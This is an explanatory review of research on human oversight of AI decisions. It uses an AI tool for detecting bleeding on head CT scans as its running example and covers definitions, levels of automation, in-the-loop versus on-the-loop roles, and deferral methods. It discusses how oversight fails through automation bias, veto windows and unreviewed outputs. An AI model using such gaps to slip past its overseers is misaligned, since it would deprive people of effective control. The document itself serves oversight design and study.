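# Human oversight of AI decisions: how technical, social and ethical research define it, measure it and assign responsibility

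## What human oversight of AI decisions is, and the three strands of research on it

Human oversight of AI decisions means that people watch what an AI system decides or recommends and step in when something is wrong. Hospitals, employers and air traffic services use such systems for decisions that affect people's health, work and safety. Regulators and engineers often propose oversight as a safeguard against the harm these systems can do. Engineers, social scientists and ethicists study oversight, but they define its success rather differently.

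In an AI-supported decision, a computer model supplies part of the judgement. The model has usually learned from past examples, and it turns new data into a score, flag, ranking or recommendation that somebody acts on. How much the person decides varies widely. A hiring manager may get a suitability score for each recorded job interview and be free to ignore it. Some insulin pumps adjust a diabetic patient's dose overnight during sleep and need the patient's input mainly at mealtimes.

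Both cases appear in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework paper by Gaube, Langer and colleagues from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The paper gives several reasons why such systems need oversight. A model's performance can decline as new cases become less like the ones it was trained on. It can fail in unfamiliar situations or during a power cut, and attackers can manipulate it. A system can also treat people unfairly or violate their privacy without any technical fault. Testing before release catches only some of these problems, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to address the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight itself fails easily, since overseers miss errors and sometimes add errors and biases of their own. They worry most about an illusion of control, in which people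 are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

### An example: a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans

Gaube and colleagues work through several cases, including a tool for reading computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. CT scans are cross-sectional X-ray images, and one urgent question on a head scan is whether there is bleeding inside the skull. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. It also moves scans with suspected bleeds up the list waiting for a radiologist, the doctor who interprets medical images, and it may supply a pre-worded report. The radiologist (in some settings an emergency clinician) reads the scan and can accept, ignore or override what the tool shows. The radiologist can change the report and signs the final version.

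The tool performs worse when the patient moved during the scan, after brain surgery, and on unusual presentations. Calcium deposits can also cause errors. A model that worked well on one hospital's scanners may work less well on another's, and its probability scores may be badly calibrated, so a score of 90 percent may not mean a 90 percent chance of a bleed. False alarms take up time, and enough of them make people less attentive to alerts. A missed bleed is more dangerous, because a radiologist who relies on the tool's sorting may be reassured when it flags nothing.

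Gaube and colleagues place the people who oversee this tool at three levels.

| Level | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The tool's output on one patient's scan | Override, ignore or correct the output; start urgent clinical action |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Patterns over many cases, such as shifts in alert rates or clusters of discrepancies | Restrict or suspend the tool, have it retrained, change staff training or protocols |
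| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, incident reports, negligence claims | Mandate retraining, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

An overseer is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene. In the example, the reporting radiologist is both an overseer and the tool's user. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at the same time. This overlap creates a problem, because the radiologist has to check a tool meant to make them faster, usually under time pressure and with interruptions.

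Human oversight follows the same loop at every level of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A radiologist sees that an AI tool has missed a bleed, judges that the patient is in danger, decides to override the output and changes the report. Over a longer period, a clinical safety officer may notice that the tool keeps missing bleeds. The hospital's radiology governance committee can then limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for some conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

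Gaube and colleagues wrote this illustrative case, along with cases on hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery, to try out a template for documenting oversight. The case describes what overseeing such a tool would involve, but contains no data on how well any hospital oversees one.

### A working definition

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system for a specific task". One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

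Oversight is deliberate only if an organisation gives the job to someone, trains that person and fits the role into its structure. A nurse who happens to notice an odd flag helps the patient but is not an overseer.

Oversight is also often shared among several people, ranks or even organisations. For example, one person checks individual outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, and developers monitor the system's behaviour over months. This requires an explicit division of tasks. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring case, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave oversight to the other.

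Monitoring means checking the system's outputs, individually or in aggregate, against a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening includes overriding an output, halting a process, escalating a case to someone else, and retraining or redesigning the system. The overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. A radiologist who suspects that the tool has deteriorated since its last update has the understanding, but can only correct reports one at a time if there is no way to reach the people who can suspend it.

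The last part concerns effectiveness, which Gaube and colleagues measure by the reduced likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways of achieving it, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a scan never reaches the AI server, the radiologist reads it unaided.
- Error detection: the overseer identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. The radiologist recognises a flagged bright spot as a calcium deposit.
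- Synergy: the overseer corrects the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

The definition requires much less than synergy. A radiologist who catches a few of the tool's worst misses has reduced harm, even if the pair is still less accurate than an ideal combination would be. The definition also leaves the word "sufficiently" open. A group of lawyers discussed this at the 2025 seminar that produced the framework, held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. According to the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement, and that legal criteria alone cannot settle it.

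The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a narrower definition. Its paper on automated decision-making (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS acknowledges that oversight can happen at other stages, but treats oversight of a running system as the most consequential because a person can still act before the output takes effect. By this standard, the radiologist is more central to oversight than the safety officer with a quarterly chart. The broader definition seems better for studying the subject, because some failures, such as a tool that does worse on one group of patients, are nearly invisible in any single case, and only someone who looks across many cases can find them.

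### Three histories behind "human in the loop"

People most often call oversight "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means that no decision is made unless a person contributes, but writers use it for much else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this broader usage to three lineages that have merged.

In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent unintended harm from an automated system. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is someone who must authorise a consequential action before the system takes it. In machine learning, the phrase originally referred to people who supply labels and corrections, which developers use to train the model further.

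With the CT tool, one radiologist can have all of these duties in the same minute. The radiologist catches a false flag and, by signing the report, authorises what follows, which may be neurosurgery. If the vendor collects corrections, the radiologist's edit also becomes training data. Preventing harm takes attention, authorising takes authority and some understanding of the consequences, and labelling takes consistency over many cases. A hospital that reports only that it has "a human in the loop" leaves unclear which of these it has provided for.

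### Technical, social and ethical research

Research on oversight falls roughly into three strands, which address different questions. Technical research examines how the person and the AI system perform together. Social research examines how people and institutions actually behave. Ethical research examines what people owe to those affected by a decision and who is accountable for it.

Technical researchers use controlled experiments, simulations and algorithm design to study models, interfaces and the combined output of person and machine. Langer and colleagues report that the technical working group at the Dagstuhl seminar divided its problems into preparing information for overseers (such as explanations or well-calibrated confidence scores), monitoring for drift and other faults, making models controllable with safe states to fall back on, and testing. Technical researchers usually measure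 success numerically. For the CT tool, they would ask whether the radiologist and tool together find more bleeds, with fewer false alarms, than either does alone.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of AI systems, reports that they found combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and there were gains in content creation. Adding people usually lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination beat both when the people were better. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect.

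That benchmark is strict, because a person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two working alone and still do better than the unaided person. For a hospital that would never let an AI tool report scans by itself, the comparison with an unaided radiologist is more relevant. The result still undercuts the assumption that adding a person to an AI system must improve its decisions.

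Technical studies tend to leave out the setting. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on "human-AI teaming" in full to identify the human arrangement each one studied. Only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. The word "team" did little to show which arrangement a paper had studied, since 14 of the 27 papers about one person working with one AI system used the vocabulary of teams or collaboration, as did 20 of the 23 about groups of human peers. Shi and colleagues contrast an endoscopist reviewing videos with AI support and a simulated intensive care team coordinating with an AI agent. A review may count both as clinical teamwork, but only the intensive care study has direct evidence about how several clinicians coordinate. They chose the 86 papers to expose problems of comparison, so the proportions do not apply to the whole field.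 Still, a reader who wants to know whether an accuracy figure would hold in a hospital needs to know who saw the AI's output and who had authority to act on it, and many papers in the sample left that out.

Social research starts from the setting in which people oversee AI. Psychologists, human factors specialists and organisational researchers interview overseers, watch them work, run workshops with them, and do experiments on attention and judgement. They tend to count oversight as successful when people can sustain it, with enough time, skill and authority, and a clear idea of their role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for example, draws on workshops in which researchers and participants design oversight together, and treats oversight as a job whose design has been neglected. The overseer is typically a domain expert, such as a radiologist, or someone trained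 specifically to detect AI failures.

Social researchers studying the CT tool would ask whether a radiologist on an ordinary night shift, with forty scans waiting, looks as carefully at the scans without a flag. Gaube and colleagues point to reasons for doubt, including the known limits of human vigilance during long passive monitoring and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. They add that productivity targets can reward accepting AI output quickly over engaging with it critically. Testing the model on stored images would not reveal these problems. But field studies in social research are often small and seldom have the correct answer to each case, so they can describe how radiologists work around the tool without establishing whether patients do better or worse, or whether the radiologists' practice is good enough.

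In ethical research, philosophers and legal scholars study that last matter, mainly through conceptual analysis and argument from cases. They define successful oversight as a relation between a person and a decision. In a Dagstuhl seminar talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz proposed that an effective overseer needs sufficient control over the system and its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, and fitting intentions for the role. They argued that meeting these conditions is equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. A later working group at the seminar listed self-control as a further factor.

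Oversight can be effective in this sense without preventing harm. A radiologist may have the power to override the tool, understand it and mean well, and still miss a faint bleed. Few harms may occur, on the other hand, when an inattentive radiologist signs whatever an excellent tool proposes. An ethicist would object to this second arrangement, but an engineer might not.

The ethical questions about the CT tool include whether a hospital may let software decide that an unflagged patient waits longer, and whether it is fair to hold the reporting radiologist answerable for a miss when a vendor chose the alarm threshold. Argument can settle which conditions would make the answer yes, but not whether a given department meets them. Conditions such as "sufficient control" are also hard to turn into something an auditor could check. Ethical work that ignores the evidence on attention risks setting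 duties that nobody could carry out.

The three strands are only a way of sorting the research, and some studies belong to more than one. An experiment on automation bias, for example, uses the methods of technical research to study behaviour. The definition by Gaube and colleagues involves all three strands, since "monitor" partly concerns interfaces, "distributed" concerns organisation, and "sufficiently" is a value judgement. Most of the law also involves all three. As Mitchell and colleagues note, the AI Act's idea of effective oversight includes both the ability to interpret and override outputs and vigilance against automation bias, so a legal requirement about design incorporates a finding from psychology.

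### Other ways to divide the subject

Gaube and colleagues sort the conditions of effective oversight into human, technical and organisational factors, rather than sorting research by question. Human factors are the overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour. Technical factors include the reliability of the model and the quality of the interface and warnings. Organisational factors cover time, resources and the allocation of responsibility. All of these can be changed. If radiologists keep missing the tool's errors, for example, a hospital could train them, buy better software or give them more time per scan. This is probably the most useful of the divisions as a practical guide, but it leaves out ethical questions, such as whether the hospital ought to use the tool at all, because they are not factors that anyone can adjust.

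Scholars of autonomous weapons have used three layers (technical, socio-technical and governance) to sort the places where control can be present or missing. In the technical layer, someone must be able to retrieve what the system did and why. In the socio-technical layer, the operators must have the skill to interpret that record. In the governance layer, some institution must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Attempts to account for a bad outcome can fail in any layer. If a bleed is missed on a scan, for example, the software may have kept no log, the radiologist may be unable to interpret the log, or nobody may ask for an explanation.

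The weapons scholars divide each of these layers into before, during and after deployment, which gives nine cells. They found one cell empty, because no institution supervised the system while it was in use. The same check is useful in a hospital, where a committee approves the CT tool beforehand and an inquiry examines serious incidents afterwards. Something roughly like Gaube and colleagues' systemic level, with its dashboards, audits and power to suspend, would have to cover the period between.

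The layers suit questions about accountability better than the three strands do, because they show where the failure occurred. They suit a survey of research less well, because a technical study and an ethical essay on the radiologist's decision to override would both belong to the socio-technical layer, despite having little in common in method or in what counts as an answer.

### What reviews of the literature have found

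The first difficulty in research on oversight is its vocabulary. Breckner, Neumayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Changing Nature of Human-AI Relations*, screened 803 records and analysed the terms in 658 of them. They describe a great variety of terms, which grew as the field moved from speaking of "interaction" between people and AI to "collaboration". They warn that this growth invites two errors. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do. "Human in the loop" invites the jingle fallacy because the term has separate histories. The jangle fallacy is a risk when one community writes about "human-AI teams", another writes about "hybrid intelligence", and neither reads the other's work.

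Puerta-Beldarrain, Gómez-Carmona and colleagues (2025), in *A Multifaceted Vision of the Human-AI Collaboration*, list eleven research fields that use the idea of collaboration, each with its own emphasis. Human-robot collaboration is about machines that share a physical space with people. Interactive machine learning is about users who help build a model through repeated rounds of feedback. Human-computer interaction focuses on intuitive and efficient ways for users to deal with autonomous systems. Puerta-Beldarrain and colleagues conclude that this fragmentation hinders a common understanding. Their list also shows that collaboration is a much wider subject than oversight. Several of the fields aim to get more out of the machine, and a result about productive collaboration may have no bearing on whether anyone would notice the machine's mistakes.

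Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, find that most research on human oversight is either experimental or largely conceptual. In the controlled experiments, participants verify AI output on mostly artificial tasks, and researchers measure success by proxy. The conceptual work offers frameworks, arguments and theories. Research on how people oversee AI systems in real settings has only begun. By that description, Gaube and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled belong to the first group.

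Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps with little human direction between them. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, who do not present their findings as fully general. The developers set limits on an agent before giving it a task and worked out plans with it. Some of their oversight therefore took place before there was any output to check, and a focus on reviewing finished output would miss it.

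## Where the person stands in the decision

A developer who limits what an AI agent may do before it starts work has a different role in the decision from a radiologist who signs a finished report. Engineers first classified these roles by how much of the work the machine does. More recent schemes classify them by whether a decision could go ahead without the person, or by when the person can step in. The same arrangement often has different names in different schemes.

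### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over parts of this work. In one experimental system, an operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt, watch it do so, and regain control by pulling on a control stick. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not. They never intended the levels as guidance for designers.

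*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the ten levels their widely cited form. The right-hand column below adds an imaginary version of the CT tool at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | A CT tool at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist reads the scan unaided |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every finding the scan might show |
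| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the three likeliest findings |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests that there is a bleed |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Sends its report once the radiologist approves it |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Sends its report after ten minutes unless the radiologist stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends its report and notifies the radiologist |
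| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Sends its report, which the radiologist can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sends its report and notifies the radiologist only of cases it selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts entirely alone | Sends its report with no radiologist involved |

The tool described earlier is at roughly level 4 or 5 for the report, because it may supply a draft but the radiologist signs. It is at a much higher level for the waiting list, because it moves suspected bleeds up without asking anyone. To allow for such differences, Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level. They offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. By 2000, the levels had become design guidance,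 which was not their purpose in the 1978 report.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and recommends designing for high levels of both. It argues that a single scale from human control to full automation makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. For example, a CT tool could analyse every scan by itself and still let radiologists dismiss its markings, adjust its alarm threshold or switch it off.

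*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) keeps the idea of levels but first sorts decisions by who has the authority to make them. Its scale has ten types in which a person decides and the AI contributes less and less, and ten in which these roles are reversed. No single level on that scale describes the tool, because the radiologist decides on the report with the AI as a contributor, while the AI decides the order of the waiting list.

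### Approval and veto

If the radiologist is called away, the report waits at level 5 but goes out unread at level 6. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between these two adjacent levels, and that the scale wrongly represents the change as just one more increment. They compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch.

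By contrast, an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, holds that the debate over whether operators should stay "in the loop" is really about which level of automation to use. Pilots and air traffic controllers have long had this debate.

A radiologist with an hour to veto a decision on a quiet shift has far more control than one with five seconds. But however long the window is, the system acts if nobody objects, so errors go through when the radiologist is absent. Under an approval rule, the same absence causes a delay. Baum and Laux seem right that veto and approval are different kinds of arrangement, although approval isn't always safer. When a patient has a bleed inside the skull, a delay can do as much harm as an error.

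They build their definitions on this difference:

- A person is a human-in-the-loop in a decision process if, and only if, the process cannot effectively produce an output without that person's contribution.
- A person is a human-on-the-loop if, and only if, the process always effectively produces an output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override that output, or the process itself.

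"By default" means that nobody outside the process intervenes. An output can be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a final decision. Under both definitions, the person has the role because of this causal fact, so a job title or a seat in a control room is not enough.

The word "effectively" determines how to classify a mandatory sign-off. If a CT tool drafts a report that has no effect until a radiologist signs it, the radiologist is in the loop, even if signing is entirely routine.

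A person who watches without intervening is a harder case. Suppose reports go out automatically while a radiologist watches, and the radiologist could stop any of them but stops none. The radiologist makes no causal difference to the reports, because each would have gone out the same way with no one watching. Baum and Laux still value the watching, because the radiologist would have stopped a defective report, and a report that has passed a competent watcher is in some sense certified. They think much of effective oversight consists of such watching. It is hard to verify from outside, though, because the record may look the same whether the radiologist was vigilant or asleep.

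When the watcher stops or changes a report, that intervention becomes necessary to that outcome, which is why being on the loop can feel like being in it. The difference shows only across many outputs, because a person in the loop is necessary for all of them and a person on the loop only for the ones where they intervened.

### When the person can step in

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of being on the loop:

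- Synchronous: the person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene before an output takes effect.
- Asynchronous: the person reviews past operation, for example in daily logs or weekly audits, and changes how the system will behave in future.
- Anticipatory: the person sets limits on what the system may do before it operates, and revises them in light of how it behaves.

Review is synchronous if the person can still stop the output in question and asynchronous if they cannot, however much time has passed. Baum and Laux therefore classify a reviewer who checks a batch of decisions before their release as synchronous, with a delay. This example fits poorly with their own definitions. If the batch is held until someone has reviewed it, its release depends on the reviewer, who is therefore in the loop. The example works if the batch goes out at a set time whether or not anyone has reviewed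 it.

Anticipatory oversight also needs a boundary, since every design choice limits what a system will later do. Baum and Laux set three conditions. The person must be shaping a system already in service, have a specific setting in mind, and be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is ordinary design. A system is "in service" from its release by the provider (the vendor, for the CT tool) until its withdrawal. Within that period, the deployer (the hospital) goes through rounds of setting up, using and inspecting the tool, so a hospital committee that changes the settings between rounds still meets the first condition.

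The main example is a self-driving car. The car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can override the choice, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law, the driver has anticipatory influence over it. The same driver holds all these positions during one journey, so whether the car has a human in the loop depends on which decision is being considered.

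The same categories apply to the people who work with the CT tool, but each output has to be considered separately. The radiologist who signs the report is in the loop for the report but at most on the loop for the waiting list, because the tool reorders the scans by itself. A radiologist who hears that an unflagged patient is getting worse can open that scan early, which is a synchronous intervention. Gaube and colleagues note that fully automated triage could leave people with minimal involvement.

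The radiologist's signature doesn't protect patients from the tool's mistakes in ordering the waiting list, though it is probably the safeguard a hospital would mention first. If the tool misses a bleed, the patient has already waited longer by the time a radiologist has a report to sign.

Senior radiologists who audit past reports and safety officers who track the tool's performance are on the loop asynchronously. A governance committee that limits the tool to certain patients exercises anticipatory oversight if it can revise the limit. So does a hospital that tunes an alarm threshold for its own scanners and reviews it each quarter, but a threshold that the vendor fixes for all its customers is part of the tool's design.

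The line between the asynchronous and anticipatory modes is less firm than Baum and Laux suggest, because an audit may lead the committee to impose a limit, and both affect only future scans. The modes differ more clearly in what people examine. Auditors judge whether past outputs were acceptable, while the committee judges whether the tool's range of possible outputs is narrow enough. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory oversight to stay workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to review.

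### Judging with the machine or through it

Two people with the same causal position can differ in how independent their judgement is of the machine. Baum and Laux call the relationship complementary when person and machine form separate judgements, and hybrid when the content of the person's judgement depends on how the machine represents the situation. They distinguish the two by asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means.

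This second dimension varies independently of the first. A judge who consults a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending is in the loop, and the relationship is complementary because the judge can also draw on legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. A surgeon whose augmented-reality display adds AI-generated tissue boundaries to the view of the patient is also in the loop, but the relationship is hybrid because the surgeon could not perceive those boundaries without the display. A safety operator who watches warehouse robots through dashboards and camera feeds, and steps in based on their own assessment, is on the loop in a complementary relationship.

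The most troubling combination is being on the loop in a hybrid relationship. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts by itself, and the clinician can change its priorities, adjust its thresholds or escalate a case it missed. After long use, however, the clinician has learned to identify danger the way the system's models do, and still does so when overriding an alert. Oversight is most useful when the person and the system make different errors. If the system has never treated some pattern as dangerous, the system and a clinician who has learned from it are both likely to miss that pattern.

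By this test, the radiologist's relationship with the CT tool is complementary, because a trained radiologist could read the scan without the tool. But the test concerns only what the person could do, so a radiologist who is able to read the whole scan but looks only at the highlighted regions passes it without providing an independent check. Baum and Laux accept that complementary and hybrid relationships differ by degree, and leave measuring the difference to empirical research.

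### Who counts as an overseer

Baum and Laux use "overseer" more narrowly than "human-on-the-loop". An overseer, in their sense, is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, is in a position to do both, and does so to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Someone who merely supplies a required approval is therefore not an overseer in that capacity. When a radiologist is both approver and overseer, Baum and Laux see a conflict between keeping a process running and keeping a critical distance from it. Where nobody else can do the job, they recommend adding independent overseers at other levels of the organisation and designing the system to show when the person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

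In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as operational work, before or during a system's use, that aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to prevent future ones. They draw partly on research into company boards, which describes control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as supervising other people's activities without carrying them out directly. By this standard, a radiologist who corrects a draft report before it goes out exercises control, and a later audit is oversight. This is almost the reverse of the European Data Protection Supervisor's usage, which centres on the running system.

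Manheim and Homewood do not apply their own distinction between oversight and control strictly. They count red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its release, as oversight. They also describe "active oversight" as real-time monitoring by people who intervene or fix failures. They explain that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. On this reading, their distinction is useful because it separates noticing a problem from being able to stop it, and the timing is secondary. For example, a hospital that monitors an AI tool well but has no procedure for suspending it has oversight without control.

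Legal scholarship on the draft of the EU's AI Act also divided overseers into first-degree and second-degree. A first-degree overseer can change what the initial output will be, as when a doctor weighs an AI system's treatment suggestion or a content moderator decides whether a flagged post stays online. A second-degree overseer, such as an auditor or an appeals board, can only correct an output after it exists. Baum and Laux acknowledge this as an early version of their own distinction, but their requirement is stricter, and they count a person as in the loop only if there would have been no output without that person.

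Developers are difficult to place in this division. A developer who sets the fraud score above which a bank cancels card payments influences every later cancellation without seeing any of them. Under the legal scheme, whether developers count as overseers has to be decided case by case.

The table applies the schemes to four arrangements for the CT tool.

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood | Degree of overseer |
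|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist must sign each report before it goes out | In the loop | Control | First |
| Reports go out after ten minutes unless a radiologist stops them | On the loop, synchronous | Control, set off by active oversight | First |
| A senior radiologist audits last month's reports | On the loop, asynchronous | Oversight | Second |
| A committee limits the tool to certain patients | On the loop, anticipatory | Oversight as a committee decision; control once the software enforces it | Unclear |

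The disagreement is clearest in the case of the ten-minute veto. For Baum and Laux, a trained radiologist with enough time to act is an overseer in the full sense. For Manheim and Homewood, the radiologist mostly exercises control. In the legal scheme, the radiologist is a first-degree overseer only if the "initial output" is the report that goes out. If it is the draft, the oversight is second-degree, because the radiologist is correcting something that already exists.

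The label matters when a rule or contract requires "human oversight". A hospital that relies only on signatures could claim oversight under the legal scheme. Baum and Laux would reply that a signature alone is a step in producing the report, and Manheim and Homewood would reply that the hospital has control but still lacks later review. The label also affects which weaknesses people look for. With a required signature, the main worry is whether the radiologist has time to read the scan first. With a veto, it is whether the radiologist will notice the problem within ten minutes. With an audit, it is how many patients the tool can harm before a pattern emerges, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

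Manheim and Homewood recommend recording each oversight measure's timing, the risks it addresses, what the person does, the conditions it needs to work, how it can fail, and when someone will review it. If a hospital filled in this record honestly, choosing the wrong label for the measure would matter little.

### Where the process begins and ends

All these classifications depend on where one draws the boundary of the process. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human quality control. One can describe the same line either as a machine that makes products and a separate inspector who oversees it and removes the faulty ones, or as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood regard this choice as a management decision, though it can affect how the factory supervises the line in practice.

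Baum and Laux acknowledge that their definitions face the same difficulty. If the process is the tool producing a flag, the radiologist is outside it and can only correct the result. If the process is the hospital producing a report, the radiologist is a necessary part of it. A hospital could therefore pick whichever description makes its arrangements look best.

The classification still has a factual basis. Once someone has named an output and the moment it takes effect, they can determine whether it would take effect if the person did nothing. In the factory, the test is whether products still ship when the inspector is off sick. Shipping stops if every item must pass the inspector, but continues if the inspector picks faulty items off a moving belt. Neither of the two descriptions of the factory settles this, and it probably matters more to the customer than which description is used.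 An approval screen that approves automatically when nobody responds looks like level 5 to the person using it, but by the same test it works like level 6.

The choice of which output to describe remains open, but it should depend on the possible harm. For the CT tool, a hospital would have to consider at least the report and the order of the waiting list, because either can injure a patient. A description of the report alone would be accurate, but it would omit the order of the waiting list, which people influence least.

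A mixed arrangement is harder to classify under these definitions. Suppose a CT tool issued its own report for every scan it classified with high confidence as showing no bleed, and passed the others to a radiologist. The radiologist would not be in the loop for the process as a whole, because many reports would go out without a radiologist's review. But the process would not always produce an output by default either, since the uncertain scans would wait. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a looser definition that might cover this case. It counts a system as human-on-the-loop if it can complete tasks without human intervention, or almost can, "under normal conditions". Baum and Laux's definitions would require splitting the process in two. The radiologist would be in the loop for the scans passed on, and no one would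 have a position in the rest unless someone monitored the automatic reports. The tool would then determine for each scan whether a radiologist had any part in the decision.

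## How a system chooses which cases go to a person

Much technical research treats oversight as dividing cases between an AI system and a person. The system decides the cases it can handle and defers the rest to the person. The aim is to use the person's limited time where it prevents the most errors.

### Passing on the least certain cases

The simplest method, selective prediction, uses only the model's confidence. The model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Suppose a CT tool gives one scan a 97 percent probability of bleeding, another 3 percent and a third 55 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, it reports a bleed on the first and no bleed on the second, and leaves the third to a radiologist. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors in the automatic reports and more scans for the radiologist.

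Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes such a system for mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. The system refers a mammogram to a radiologist when it is not sure enough to rule out suspicious findings. Its developers tested it on about 1.2 million past examinations, so the results cannot show how radiologists would read the referred images in daily practice.

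In an invented example, an AI system is right on 920 of 1,000 cases and passes its 200 least certain cases to a person. The system would have been right on 70 percent of those 200, so they contain 60 of its 80 errors. Passing them on reduces the total number of errors only if the person gets fewer than 60 of them wrong.

| Who decides the 200 uncertain cases | Errors in the 800 the AI keeps | Errors in the 200 | Total errors |
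|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| A person who is right on 85% of them | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| The same person under load, right on 68% | 20 | 64 | 84 |
| A person who is never wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Deferring these cases helps only if the person is more than 70 percent accurate on them. A radiologist's accuracy over all scans is the wrong figure to check, because the deferred scans are probably harder than average.

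The method also needs a confidence score that separates likely errors from the rest. If the AI picked the 200 cases at random, it would have made about 16 errors on them, while the person, who is right 85 percent of the time, would make 30. The total would rise to 94 errors, more than if the AI had decided every case.

### Learning to defer

Selective prediction ignores what the person is good at. Madras and colleagues (2018) proposed learning to defer, in which developers train the model to take the person's likely errors into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed the approach further. Training minimises a joint loss, which counts the errors of whichever party decides each case:

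L = average of [ (1 − r) × (machine's loss) + r × (person's loss + c) ]

Here r is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it does not, and c is the cost of asking the person. If every error has a loss of 1, the best rule is to defer a case whenever

person's probability of error + c < machine's probability of error.

This loss is hard to minimise directly, because r jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag treated "pass this to the person" as one more answer the model can give, and trained the model with a smoother loss that leads to the same best rule as the original. Joint training can also change the model itself, lowering its accuracy on cases the person will handle in order to raise it on the cases the model keeps.

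The two methods can send different scans to the radiologist. The table below uses invented probabilities, a confidence threshold of 80 percent and a penalty of 0.05 for asking the radiologist.

| Scan | Tool's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan | 0.01 | 0.01 | Tool decides | Tool decides |
| Calcium deposit that looks like a bleed | 0.10 | 0.02 | Tool decides | Radiologist decides |
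| Scan after brain surgery | 0.30 | 0.10 | Radiologist decides | Radiologist decides |
| Scan blurred by movement | 0.30 | 0.35 | Radiologist decides | Tool decides |

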